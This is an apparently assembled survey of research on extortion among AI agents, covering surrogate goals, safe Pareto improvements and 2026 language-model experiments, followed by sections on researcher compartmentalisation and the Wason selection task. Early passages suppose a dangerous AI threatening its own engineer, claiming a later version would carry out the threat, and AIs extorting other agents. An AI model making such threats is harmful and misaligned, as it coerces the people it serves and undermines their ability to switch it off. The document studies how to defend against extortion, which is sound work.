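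Extorters also need ways to commit themselves. One way is to carry out part of the threat as a demonstration, which is difficult if the punishment would happen in the distant future. The side with more ways to commit itself has the advantage, so it helps to give targets more of them and deny them to extorters.

The ability to predict the other side has less clear implications. If Alice and Bob could read each other's minds perfectly, Bob might win by visibly refusing to pay, or Alice might win by visibly committing to press the button. Being the worse predictor could even be an advantage, because an AI that understood Bob perfectly would see that he had committed to refuse, while Bob could not see the AI's commitments. Baumann recommends more research on this question rather than a preventive measure.

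Baumann also suggests spreading disapproval of extortion itself, because threats are pointless in a population that never gives in and punishes anyone who tries extortion. If people disapproved only of particular threats, those with unusual values would be unprotected, because nobody else would mind what happened to the things they cared about.

People who share values could retaliate together when someone threatens those values. This gives them some reason to persuade others to share their values, but a more widely held value is also a more tempting target. An AI might also be able to deter extortion by splitting itself into several agents. If Bob became ten agents with $1,000 each, an extorter would gain less from each of them and might face retaliation from all ten. But if the ten failed to coordinate, the extorter could extort them one at a time. Baumann isn't confident that splitting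 up would help.

He also considers several extorters competing for the same victim by making ever larger threats. The victim could not satisfy them all, so one of them might well carry out a threat. But he doubts this would work well for the extorters, since a victim facing so many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

Much of the defense against extortion takes place before anyone makes a threat. Potential targets can form alliances, build a record of cooperation that extorters would not want to lose, or hold their wealth in forms useless to others, such as knowledge. An engineer working on a dangerous AI can make sure there is a way to switch it off. Even then, the AI might claim that a later version of itself would carry out its threat.

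Another factor is each side's decision theory. An agent that considers only the effects of its actions may be unable to commit to a pointless punishment, but it will give in to a threat it finds credible. An updateless agent might ignore evidence that makes a threat more credible. It might also refrain from extortion, reasoning that before it knew its position, it was as likely to be a victim as an extorter. These differences give designers a reason to consider how an AI makes decisions as well as what it wants. Baumann's other factors include whether a target can secretly sabotage what it has agreed to do, whether it can hide what it values, and how much risk each side will accept.

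For several of these factors, nobody knows which direction of change would help, so a well-meant intervention could end up helping extorters. This strengthens the objection that the work is intractable. Critics add that it is almost impossible to know how anything done now will affect the distant future. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that researchers do not have to forecast the whole future if they can influence which long-lasting state the world settles into, or leave later generations better equipped. But the Center admits that it may still be very hard to tell which lasting states are more dangerous.

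### Surrogate goals

The most developed proposal is the surrogate goal, which could be built into an AI from the start. It is an extra, harmless goal that an agent adopts so that extorters will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent that cares about survival and also comes to care strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead.

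Money makes the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose Bob hands his affairs to an AI agent, and designs it to treat Alice burning $500 of her own money as being just as bad as Alice destroying his $10,000. She can then make either threat:

| What happens | Alice has | Bob has, if she threatened his money | Bob has, if she threatened to burn her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
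| Bob's agent pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob's agent refuses and Alice follows through | $9,500 | $0 | $10,000 |

Suppose the agent refuses one threat in five and Alice always follows through. She gains $700 on average whichever threat she makes. Bob loses an average of $2,800 if she threatens his money, but only $800 if she threatens to burn her own. The surrogate goal removes the large loss Bob would suffer when his agent refuses, but it does not stop extortion from succeeding, and he still loses $1,000 whenever the agent pays.

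Alice has no reason yet to prefer the harmless threat, so DiGiovanni's version makes it slightly cheaper for her. The agent might respond to a threat to burn $499 exactly as it would to a threat against Bob's money that would cost Alice $500.

Researchers call a change like this a safe Pareto improvement, which means it alters how agents bargain and leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Another example is an agreement to simulate a war and abide by the result instead of fighting. In both cases the parties can disagree completely about what is fair.

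Extorters lose nothing when an agent adopts a surrogate goal, unlike when it commits to refusing every threat, which they may punish. Baumann suggests that an agent might adopt a surrogate goal before trying tougher measures, so that any punishment for those measures would also fall on the harmless target.

### Where surrogate goals could fail

An agent must not waste effort on its surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Baumann's sphere is so specific that it would hardly ever turn up by accident. It would be neater for the agent to care about spheres only when someone makes them as a threat, but then the agent would have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

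Extorters also have to believe that the agent cares about its surrogate goal. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this conflicts with the need to avoid wasting effort on that goal. People usually learn what an agent values by watching what it does, and an agent that never does anything about platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them. AI systems whose goals outsiders could inspect directly would avoid this conflict.

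*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) uses a mathematical model to explore another problem, which arises when Alice has private information. Suppose that destroying Bob's money would cost Alice only $300, and only she knows it. She will threaten his money, because burning $499 would cost her more. Bob's agent could guard against this by taking a threat to burn $299 just as seriously as a threat to his money. But then an Alice whose real cost was $500 would have a cheaper threat available, and could expect to profit from it if the agent were more than 23% likely to pay, instead of 33%. Bob has to choose between a surrogate goal that sometimes fails and one that makes him easier to extort.

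When more people are involved, the substitute also has to matter to everyone who cares about the original target. If Bob's family cares about his life but only Bob cares about the sphere, an extorter may still prefer a death threat because it pressures the whole family. The family would need matching surrogate goals, and it is unclear how large numbers of agents could coordinate on them.

Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that a surrogate goal undermines itself. Once an agent truly cares about spheres, it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, and then another, or to delete it. Baumann answers that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, though he accepts that this may not be satisfactory. He thinks an updateless agent would avoid the problem, since it could follow a policy of taking such threats seriously without changing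 its values.

A harder problem is that a surrogate goal may make Bob bargain more recklessly. If failed threats no longer hurt him, he might prefer an agent that refuses four times in five. Alice would then lose an average of $200 on each threat to burn money, so she would have reason to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten something Bob really cares about. DiGiovanni thinks others will cooperate with such schemes only if joining them does not lead anyone to demand more. It may therefore matter whether the bargaining policy is set before or after the agent has the surrogate goal. An agent that already has the goal can sensibly decide how firmly to bargain because it has a stake in whether Alice follows through, which is missing when someone sets the policy first and expects any harm to fall on the surrogate goal.

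In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied how far these improvements can reduce coordination failures. According to the 2026 agenda, they found conditions under which every agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. Those conditions are demanding. The agents must commit independently of one another, be able to verify what the others would have done in different circumstances, and not expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join. In a later post, listed on its *Research* page for 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk says an agent may still stay out to demand more, to look aggressive, or because the parties cannot agree on which improvement to use.

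### Testing the idea on language models

The first experiments with surrogate goals appeared in April 2026 in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers wanted a model to give in to both threats equally often.

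The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals to the model and tell it to adopt one. The second was to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate conversations. In the first, the model checks whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one in the second conversation, then responds to the rewritten threat in the third without seeing the original. The fourth method added special training for the rewriting step.

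Fine-tuning and the three-conversation method both worked much better than simple instructions. The researchers also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-conversation method changed the models' behaviour least, by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

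These experiments show that an AI agent can treat a harmless threat much like a harmful one. No extorter was choosing between the two threats, so the experiments do not show that one would switch to the harmless threat. Each scenario also had an obvious harmless equivalent and only two responses, to give in or refuse. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old.

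In the preparatory work, some models seemed inclined never to give in, while even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats (such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas) as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to write special instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour before they could test anything. An agent that gives in to meaningless threats is easy to exploit, and researchers can discover this flaw without imagining a terrible future.

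### Bargaining rules that ignore threats

A different approach is to change how agents divide the gains from cooperation, so that the power to cause harm doesn't increase an agent's share. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, part of a series of mathematical posts on LessWrong, starts with rules under which it does. These rules base each party's share on an imagined contest in which everyone tries to maximise their own payoff minus their opponent's.

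Suppose Alice and Bob can earn $100 together and nothing apart. Without weapons, such a rule gives them $50 each. Now Alice acquires a device that would cost Bob $60 and herself $10 if she used it. In the imagined contest she can finish $50 ahead of him, so the rule adds half of that lead to her $50. She gets $75 and Bob gets $25, although she never uses the device. Agents that bargained this way would have an incentive to invent more harmful devices.

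The series then looks for rules under which acquiring the device would leave the split at $50 each. It finds promising candidates, at least for two parties who can pay each other, but some kinds of conditional threat still cause problems. Ordinary trade can also look like a threat. A baker who has already baked a loaf and will throw it away unless someone pays is, in a sense, threatening to destroy something valuable. A rule that ignored this threat would let the customer have the loaf for next to nothing. One answer is to agree on a price before the baker buys the flour.

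### Does alignment research already cover this?

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what people want, is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks, which are risks of vast suffering. Even if an AI faithfully shared human compassion, an extorter could exploit it. And AIs that do not share human values might still avoid destructive conflicts if they had good ways of settling disputes.

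A sensible alignment measure could even prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could make an exception for this case with little downside, but they would have to know about surrogate goals to think of it.

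A stronger form of the objection is that advanced AIs will work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they will probably use safe Pareto improvements unaided, but they, or the people directing them, might first make crude commitments that rule the improvements out. This makes the case for the research more modest, since its main task becomes keeping options open until more capable systems can use them. The Center has started to test whether current models recommend commitments that would close off those options, and it hopes to persuade AI companies to avoid such commitments where doing so is easy.

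In practice, the two fields overlap a good deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists eight summer research fellows, six of whom were studying the personalities that language models develop, a topic close to mainstream alignment research. Only one was working on safe Pareto improvements. The Center says very limited capacity is holding back its work on these improvements, so it arranged a four-week online course for August 2026 to find more people who could do this work.

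## The case for and against compartmentalising

Anyone who studies AI extortion has to decide how much to let the work affect the rest of their life. Advice to compartmentalise can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

### Three practices with one name

A researcher might compartmentalise in one of three ways. They might block out their feelings while working, for example by treating the suffering in a threat they are modelling as a number in a table and not dwelling on what it stands for. They might let themselves feel whatever they feel at work but not think about extortion outside it. Or they might think about the subject freely but not let their conclusions change any other belief or plan.

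People can do any of these without the others. One researcher might feel nothing at work but lie awake thinking about the model, then rewrite the team's plans because of it. Another might find the work upsetting but forget it by evening and never let a result affect anything else.

Most of the published debate is about the habit that LessWrong users criticise as compartmentalisation, which is closest to quarantining. A friend who says "don't take it home with you" is recommending switching off. Experiments on thought suppression and on rest from work provide evidence about whether people can do these things at will, which is a separate question from whether they should.

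### Weedkiller and religious converts

A LessWrong commenter defends quarantining with a neat example. Somebody shows you a convincing argument that the weedkiller paraquat is an effective health tonic. You believe it, you want to be healthy, and you can't think of any logical reason not to drink it, but you still don't. The argument had a flaw somewhere, and you survived because you didn't act on your belief. The commenter thinks evolution could not produce brains that spot every flaw, so it produced people who often fail to act on their stated beliefs.

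Another commenter doubted that evolution selected for compartmentalising. The mind may be a collection of mechanisms that evolved separately, with nothing to make them agree. If so, the protection compartmentalising gives is partly luck, and we have no reason to expect it to work well against unfamiliar dangers.

A stronger objection to the example is that people may demand more confidence before doing something that could kill them than before agreeing with an argument. Suppose the tonic would make your life 1 unit better if the argument were right and 10,000 units worse if it were wrong. Drinking it would make sense only if you were more than 99.99% sure. Someone who was 99% convinced could therefore refuse to drink it without compartmentalising the belief. They could let the belief influence everything they did, as long as they were honest with themselves about their uncertainty.

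*Reason as memetic immune disorder* (Phil Goetz, 2009) argues more broadly that a culture that has lived with a dangerous idea for long enough develops a kind of immunity, in the form of blind spots that stop people from acting on the idea. A person who reasons their way past the blind spots may keep the dangerous idea. Goetz grew up hearing missionaries' stories about converts who had just read the Bible for the first time. Some insisted on following Old Testament commandments, and some prayed and assumed God would do what they asked, whereas people raised in a religion learn which parts they can ignore.

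The comparison fits AI extortion quite well. The idea is recent, and hardly anyone has grown up around people who take it seriously and still lead ordinary lives. A newcomer who reads about Roko's basilisk and can't sleep is in a similar position to Goetz's converts.

Goetz's evidence is weaker than his analogy. One reader pointed out that converting as an adult takes zeal to begin with, so converts might be more extreme even if immunity had nothing to do with it. Goetz also gives an example in which the blind spot was the danger. Americans long believed that all people were equal, but their blind spots were so large that the belief did not even move them to free their slaves.

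Goetz suggests two safeguards. One is to be very careful when you find yourself deviating from everyone around you, though he thinks most people are already too careful about this. The other is to listen to your feelings, because if a conclusion seems repulsive, you may have lost your immunity to something. This second safeguard supports quarantining, because it gives a reason to hold back from acting on a repulsive conclusion. But it also counts against blocking out the feeling, since a researcher who has learned to feel nothing about the subject won't notice the warning.

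### Arguments that always sound right

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) reached a similar view in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient chronology, and found him obviously correct until he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct. He went back and forth like this through several more rounds of replies. He stopped after reading other cranks, who were about as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors, even when a brilliant argument against them makes sense to him.

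He says this is what probability theory recommends. How far a convincing argument should move you depends on how much more often you find arguments convincing when their claims are true than when they are false. Suppose you think a claim has a 1% chance of being true. If you would find the argument convincing 90% of the time whether or not the claim was true, hearing it should leave you at 1%. If you would find it convincing 90% of the time when the claim was true and 30% of the time when it was false, you should go up to about 3%. Even a fairly good judge of arguments shouldn't move far after hearing a single convincing one.

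Alexander described his essay as probably just compartmentalisation from another angle, but his policy differs from the weedkiller case because the person with the weedkiller believes the argument without acting on it. Alexander doesn't believe the argument, so he has no belief to keep separate from his actions.

A law student who had been researching compulsory sterilisation in America commented on a repost of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for it. When the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student thought wrong about everything else, and he gave no reasons. Butler may have been lucky, as the student admits, but the other eight justices would have done better to distrust the arguments.

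Several of Alexander's readers thought he gave up too easily. One, who had some mathematical training, had dealt with confusion about AI by reading papers and textbooks and talking to researchers. Faced with an interesting but strange claim, that reader usually read one scholarly paper, then a few more if still unsure. Someone else replied that they knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as sure and thought global warming was a hoax. Another commenter recommended testing ideas against reality. Alexander answered that this was the difficulty, because the evidence usually leaves room to choose which studies to believe.

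AI extortion leaves even more room for error, because there are no real cases against which to test a theory of how superintelligences would bargain. It also resembles ideas such as Pascal's mugging, which Alexander is glad his cleverest friends don't live by. He had never heard a coherent argument against these ideas, or met anyone who fully accepted them and lived accordingly.

His argument still leaves room for researchers. He is glad that some people never develop this caution, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. He also limits the advice to subjects where a person cannot tell good arguments from bad, and a specialist can learn to tell them apart in some parts of the theory of threats. Checking whether a bargaining rule rewards extorters is closer to mathematics than to Velikovsky's theories, but predicting that extortion will shape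 the far future is much less like mathematics. A researcher could reasonably trust the first result enough to change a design without trusting the second enough to change how they live.

### Blocking out the suffering

Dawn Drescher, who wants more people to work on s-risks, has responded to the worry that the subject is too sad. She says that in practice the work consists of writing game theory simulations and papers, which makes it "easy to block out thoughts of suffering itself", and she encourages doubters to try it. She is defending blocking out feelings, which doesn't require researchers to isolate a conclusion from the rest of their thinking. Her argument doesn't cover how they feel outside working hours.

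Her description is plausible for the kind of research that Baumann and the Center on Long-Term Risk publish, which is mostly about payoffs and commitments. But she would like to recruit people, and she doesn't report asking other researchers whether they found it easy.

An argument about golf among LessWrong users helps show how far compartmentalising can go. One user, pjeby, claimed that golfers play better by picturing every shot as a hole-in-one, and so have to keep realistic expectations out of mind during the swing. A former competitive pistol shooter objected that aiming at a target is different from believing you will hit it. Another user, JenniferRM, thought the two sides were describing different mental processes, one for keeping distractions away in the minutes before a shot and the other for working out, three days earlier, whether to bet on yourself.

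A researcher checking a proof about threats can put the victims out of mind, because picturing them won't help to find a missing minus sign. But to decide whether the project deserves another year, the researcher needs to understand what harm the numbers represent.

### Salamon's case against walls in the mind

The fullest argument on the other side comes from Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010), she asks the reader to imagine designing an intelligent mind. The designer has to reward the mind for progress towards its goals, but the mind will learn to fake that progress. For example, a creature rewarded for feeling important will surround itself with people who agree with it. The designer also has to make the mind update every belief that new evidence affects, but there are far too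 many beliefs to revise each time.

She thinks evolution solved neither problem. Some compartmentalising is accidental. People who have learned about the conservation of energy still flinch when a bowling ball comes towards them, and people who don't believe in ghosts are nervous in haunted houses. People also compartmentalise because the truth is painful. Someone with an unpaid bill gets a little relief each time they avoid thinking about it, but never gets the much greater relief of having paid. If this goes on, they may avoid a whole area of life in case something reminds them of the bill.

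If Salamon is right, people wall off ideas when updating on them is laborious or thinking about them is painful, whether or not the ideas are dangerous. This is a serious problem for Goetz's argument and the weedkiller argument, which both depend on people walling off roughly the right ideas. Thinking about AI extortion is laborious and painful, so researchers should expect to wall it off to some extent without trying, and nothing guarantees that they will wall off the right conclusions.

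One drawback of compartmentalising is that alignment researchers may not apply findings about extortion to the decisions they ought to affect. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without approval. A researcher could know that this rule might stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal, the harmless decoy target for threats, but think of this only when working on extortion, and so might approve the rule in a meeting about ordinary safety measures.

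In *Taking Ideas Seriously*, Will Newsome (2010) complained of similar failures, such as statisticians who play the lottery and an AI researcher who fully accepts that no god will step in to protect humanity but doesn't see that this makes advanced AI dangerous. He wanted people to carry each change of belief through everything connected to it. Even someone determined to do this can't do it all at once. One reader who had lost their religion kept catching themselves silently praying during university exams, and went on finding old habits that depended on the belief they had given up.

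Compartmentalising can also keep researchers from applying common sense. In a model with one extorter and one victim, for example, threats might nearly always succeed. Most people know that victims call the police and that neighbours shun known blackmailers. Adding other people to the model might change the result completely, but a researcher who keeps extortion theory separate from everyday knowledge may not think to add them.

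Newsome's readers disagreed about a biochemist whose book claimed that evolution could not have produced the machinery of cells. One of them, rwallace, who raised the example, thought the biochemist would have avoided a gross professional error by keeping his faith apart from his work. rwallace wrote that minds, like warships, have compartments to limit the spread of damage. Another reader thought the trouble was that the biochemist's belief in God affected his science but not the other way round.

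That reader's diagnosis fits researchers better than rwallace's remedy does. The worst arrangement is one where a conclusion about extortion can frighten someone, but their knowledge of ordinary life can't make them doubt it. Compartmentalising the conclusion would limit the fear, while testing it against that knowledge might show that it was wrong.

Readers raised other objections to the warship comparison. One said that compartments are a poor design if small holes are common and the crew never mends them because each hole floods only one compartment. Another said that a ship whose guns don't coordinate will lose the battle, and that a person with a sealed compartment is easy to manipulate. Someone could get two different decisions from that person by presenting the same situation in political or in logical terms. A researcher has this weakness if they treat a risk as urgent in a seminar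 on threats and forget it in a budget meeting.

rwallace's own example of a mistaken idea that people should contain was the technological singularity, a point at which AI advances beyond human control or prediction. Dismissing that idea looks far less safe now than it may have done in 2010. A quarantine holds back good ideas along with bad ones, and the person inside it can't tell which they have.

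Compartmentalising may also reduce motivation. Salamon thinks people often fail to pursue a goal because they know its benefits only as words and never picture them. She recommends plain language for the same reason. Remembering that "Aunt Jane is dead" hurts more than remembering that she passed away, she argues, because more of the brain understands the first version. Researchers could write about victims in the same way, plainly but not graphically. Drescher says that taking suffering out of the foreground would, if anything, reduce her own motivation, although she suggests describing s-risk work more cheerfully, for example as finding trades that benefit all our descendants, so long as an honest explanation follows.

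This is one person's guess about herself, and other people may differ. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks people often find it demotivating to contemplate vast suffering, and those who do may stay more motivated if they block out the feeling. Someone like Drescher would do better to stop thinking about the subject after work, because she could still let it move her during the day.

### What the two sides came to accept

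Salamon qualified her case in a comment under her own post, agreeing with the warship argument that removing walls can be risky. Someone who believes in hell but rarely thinks about it will behave fairly normally, while someone who follows the belief to its logical conclusion may live in constant fear. She thought most LessWrong readers could avoid such harm by being extremely careful not to let new claims overwrite old knowledge. A person with a new theory of dating, for instance, should not discard what they have learned from actual dates. When unsure, they should consider what most people would do, or what they would do themselves if they compartmentalised more, and do that if it seems the better bet.

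A user called orthonormal had followed the rule without knowing it. When they gave up religion, they kept their old ethics until they found good reasons to change particular parts. This limited the harm they did during a nihilistic period. They later revised the major moral beliefs that had really depended on religion.

The rule also answers a fear about s-risk research itself. Some worry that a person who cares only about reducing suffering, and takes ideas very seriously, will decide it would be best to destroy the world. Drescher thinks this fear is greatly exaggerated. She sees a huge gap between judging which outcomes are better and knowing what anyone should do, and says the suffering-focused people she knows care deeply about cooperating with those who have other values. In Salamon's terms, these people have accepted a disturbing claim about suffering without letting it overwrite what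 they already knew about how to treat others.

A month later, Salamon moved closer to Goetz's view. In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010), she wrote that explicit reasoning "is often nuts". Her most extreme example was Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who murdered people to promote his theory about technology. She suggested that his beliefs were about as crazy as other people's, but that he was unusually likely to act on them. One commenter replied that most of her examples showed the danger of idealism, since people who reason for their own benefit soon stop doing things that don't help them. If so, researchers who want to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale need more protection than most people, because they may never find out whether a drastic action helped.

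Salamon's answer was to keep listening to explicit reasoning while remembering how often it fails. She compares it to a friend who is often wrong, but whom you don't have to silence once you know his limitations. In a footnote she admits she has heard that studies show people can't make this kind of allowance, though she thinks keeping track of when the friend was right should at least help. If the studies are right, her safeguard is weaker than she hoped, and a crude rule against acting on explicit reasoning may work better than carefully discounting it.

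Newsome's original post warned that some ideas are bad for mental health and that it is sometimes best to leave them alone. A commenter claimed that several people on LessWrong had gone "nuts" after following big and frightening ideas all the way through, but gave no names or details. Another reader distrusted the claim that true ideas can drive people mad, because anyone could use it to protect whatever they already believed. Newsome later added a note at the top saying that he no longer endorsed the post. The note doesn't explain why or identify which claims he rejected, though he also published a separate post in 2012 about posts he repented of.

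Perhaps the most useful reply to Newsome was "Don't take ideas seriously unless you can take uncertainty seriously." Its author thought people are generally too sure of their beliefs, and that ignoring strange ideas is too broad a remedy but better than nothing for those who need it. LessWrong's reference entry *Taking Ideas Seriously*, which has the same title as Newsome's post, describes a similar trade-off. People who take a new idea seriously can act on it sooner, but they are vulnerable to convincing but wrong arguments if they lack the skill to evaluate them.

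*Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017) connects Goetz's fear with a later essay by Salamon about why people flinch from the truth. Goetz worried about joining beliefs that had been safely apart, because someone who holds a mistaken belief has to accept whatever reasoning convinces them it implies. Salamon worried about the opposite case, in which a person treats several questions as one. A researcher might resist the conclusion that some AI could make credible threats because it feels the same as "I am in danger" or "I have no right to enjoy my weekend". Separating these questions lets the researcher accept the conclusion about AI without the other two. Unlike quarantining, this leaves each statement open to evidence.

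### From Friday to Monday

Suppose a researcher's team has recommended a negotiating rule to AI developers. Late on Friday she finds that, in her model, the rule makes extorters carry out one threat in ten instead of one in a hundred. She knows what sort of threats a compassionate AI might face, and she is shaken. The practices allow her quite different things by Monday:

| Practice | What she may do | What she may not do |
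|---|---|---|
| Blocking out the feeling | Work on the model all weekend and warn her team on Monday | Dwell on what the threats would mean for the victims while she works |
| Switching off | Feel upset on Friday, note where she stopped, and act on the result on Monday | Run more cases on Saturday or go over the result in bed |
| Quarantining the conclusion | Think about it all weekend, be upset by it, and keep improving the model | Withdraw the recommendation, revise her view of other risks, or change her own plans |

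Blocking out the feeling might help her check the algebra calmly. If she is still doing so on Monday, she may present the result as a curiosity and leave her colleagues to work out that it matters. Switching off delays the work by two days. That would be a serious delay if developers were going to adopt the rule on Sunday, but otherwise it won't make the model any worse.

A strict quarantine would be absurd at the office, because she would have to leave in place a recommendation she has reason to think is harmful. It makes much more sense at home, where a rule against acting on Friday's result would protect her if she spent the weekend deciding to resign, give away her savings or never have children.

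She can get most of that protection from a temporary hold. Salamon advises people to check the track record of their own reasoning and to be wary of beliefs that change quickly. If eight of the researcher's last ten alarming results turned out to be mistakes, she should give this one about a 20% chance of being right, however convincing it felt on Friday. Delaying the recommendation for a week is then worthwhile if leaving a real fault in place would do more than five times as much harm as the delay, which is very likely. Resigning would have to pass a similar test, but it would do far more harm than the delay and would be hard to reverse.

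So on Monday she asks her colleagues to pause the recommendation and look for the mistake, and she changes nothing else in her life. If they haven't found one after a month, the pause should end. The team would then have to reconsider its other advice to developers, including advice that nobody had connected with extortion.

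## Whether the work can be done abstractly

A researcher could try to avoid dwelling on suffering by studying threats using only payoffs, probabilities and rules. One objection is that people reason badly about problems without concrete content. If so, a rule against detail would keep researchers from doing the work, or at least from doing it well. Psychologists have tested how content affects reasoning since at least the 1920s, but mostly on students solving short puzzles. Researchers who model threats for a living may reason differently.

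### Wason's four cards

The best-known puzzle is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards on a table show D, K, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

The answer is D and 7. A D without a 3 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. The 3 and the K don't matter, because the rule allows anything behind them. Most people choose D and 3, or D alone. *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971) pooled four earlier experiments, in which only 5 of the 128 participants chose the right pair.

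Practice with the logic of the puzzle did not help much. Wason and Shapiro had 24 students work through 24 cards one at a time before attempting the puzzle. Some students turned each card over and judged it against the rule, and others named something on the hidden side that would make the rule true or false. Only 7 of the 24 students then solved the puzzle.

Everyday content seemed to help a great deal. In a second experiment, 16 students got letters and numbers, and another 16 got a claim about four journeys, such as "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car". Their cards showed Manchester, Leeds, car and train, so the right answer was Manchester and train. Ten students solved the travel version, compared with two who solved the version with letters and numbers.

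This is about the strongest evidence for the objection, and it did not replicate well. Griggs and Cox (1982) tried the travel puzzle on Americans, along with a British puzzle about the stamps needed for sealed and unsealed envelopes, but could not reproduce either effect, according to *Psychology Classics* (2012). They had much more success when participants imagined being police officers checking that anyone drinking beer was old enough. The magazine Nautilus reports that 75% of those participants found the right cards.

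*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments and sorted them by kind of rule. Its percentages cover only participants who gave one of the four standard answers, so the success rates among all participants would be lower.

| Kind of rule | Experiments | Chose the right pair |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday, such as journeys | 44 | 29% |
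| What people must do, such as the drinking rule | 80 | 64% |

Everyday content improves participants' performance modestly. Rules about what people must do improve it much more, but those puzzles are also easier, because participants look for someone who might be breaking the rule and don't have to work out whether the rule is true.

### Cassava root and tattoos

The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that the kind of rule matters more than how familiar it is. In *The logic of social exchange* (1989), she invented a rule her participants could not have met before: if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. One story presented cassava root as a rationed benefit that a man had to earn with a tattoo. Another used the same sentence merely to describe what people in an imaginary culture did.

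Of 24 Harvard students, 75% solved the puzzle when the rule was a law about who could have the benefit, and 21% when it was a description. Of the same students, 46% solved it with a familiar travel rule and 25% with an abstract one. Cosmides got similar results from another 24 students when the rule was a private bargain between two people.

She concluded that evolution had equipped people to catch cheats. *A cheater-detection module?* also reports that people usually fail the selection task when the rule is a description and succeed when it is a "must" rule, but disputes the evolutionary explanation. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and called that number embarrassing for cognitive science.

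A researcher can learn from the cassava experiment without settling the dispute. Knowing who owed what to whom helped the students, and this is structural detail that didn't require them to imagine how the tattoo felt. Extortion raises similar questions, such as who made a promise and who might go back on it. A threat isn't quite the same as a rule about what people must do, so the high success rates may not carry over, but nothing in these results suggests that a researcher needs to picture the victims.

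The same experiments also show how a helpful story can mislead people. Cosmides reversed the rule for a new group, so that it became "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". Taken literally, only a tattooed man who eats no cassava root breaks this rule. But 67% of the 24 students chose the cards for the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava root, which would expose someone who took the benefit without earning it. Only one student chose the logically correct pair. The students were good at spotting cheats, and they looked for cheats regardless of how the rule was worded.

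Someone modelling threats could make a similar mistake. "If you pay, I won't attack" leaves open what happens if you refuse. A human blackmailer who says it usually means that he will attack if you refuse, but a program that follows the sentence exactly might do nothing. A researcher who relies on experience of people could therefore get the program's behaviour wrong. Writing the rule in symbols would show that it doesn't cover refusal.

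People can also get better at abstract problems. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reproduces the summary of a later version of the meta-analysis, which covers studies where participants repeated the puzzle and received feedback. They stopped choosing cards that fitted the rule and began choosing cards that could break it. Researchers can get this kind of feedback by running a model and looking for a case where their conclusion fails.

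### When content misleads

Psychologists call a more general version of this problem belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed logically from two premises. Participants accepted roughly 70% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but about 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

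Here is an invalid argument that a researcher might let through:

- All threats that succeed are credible.
- Some threats by AIs are credible.
- Therefore some threats by AIs succeed.

The conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow, because a credible threat can fail for some other reason. The fault is obvious in another argument of the same form: all cats are animals and some dogs are animals, so some dogs are cats. Removing the subject, or replacing it with a duller one, is a good way to check reasoning about something frightening.

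Abstract examples might also help people apply what they have learned to new cases. Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) describes an experiment in which Jennifer Kaminski and colleagues taught Ohio undergraduates a mathematical system with three elements and rules for combining them. Some students learned it with arbitrary shapes, and others with cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full and full. Everyone then tried to work out a children's game that followed the same rules. Students who had learned with shapes scored 76% on average, and those who had learned with cups scored 44%.

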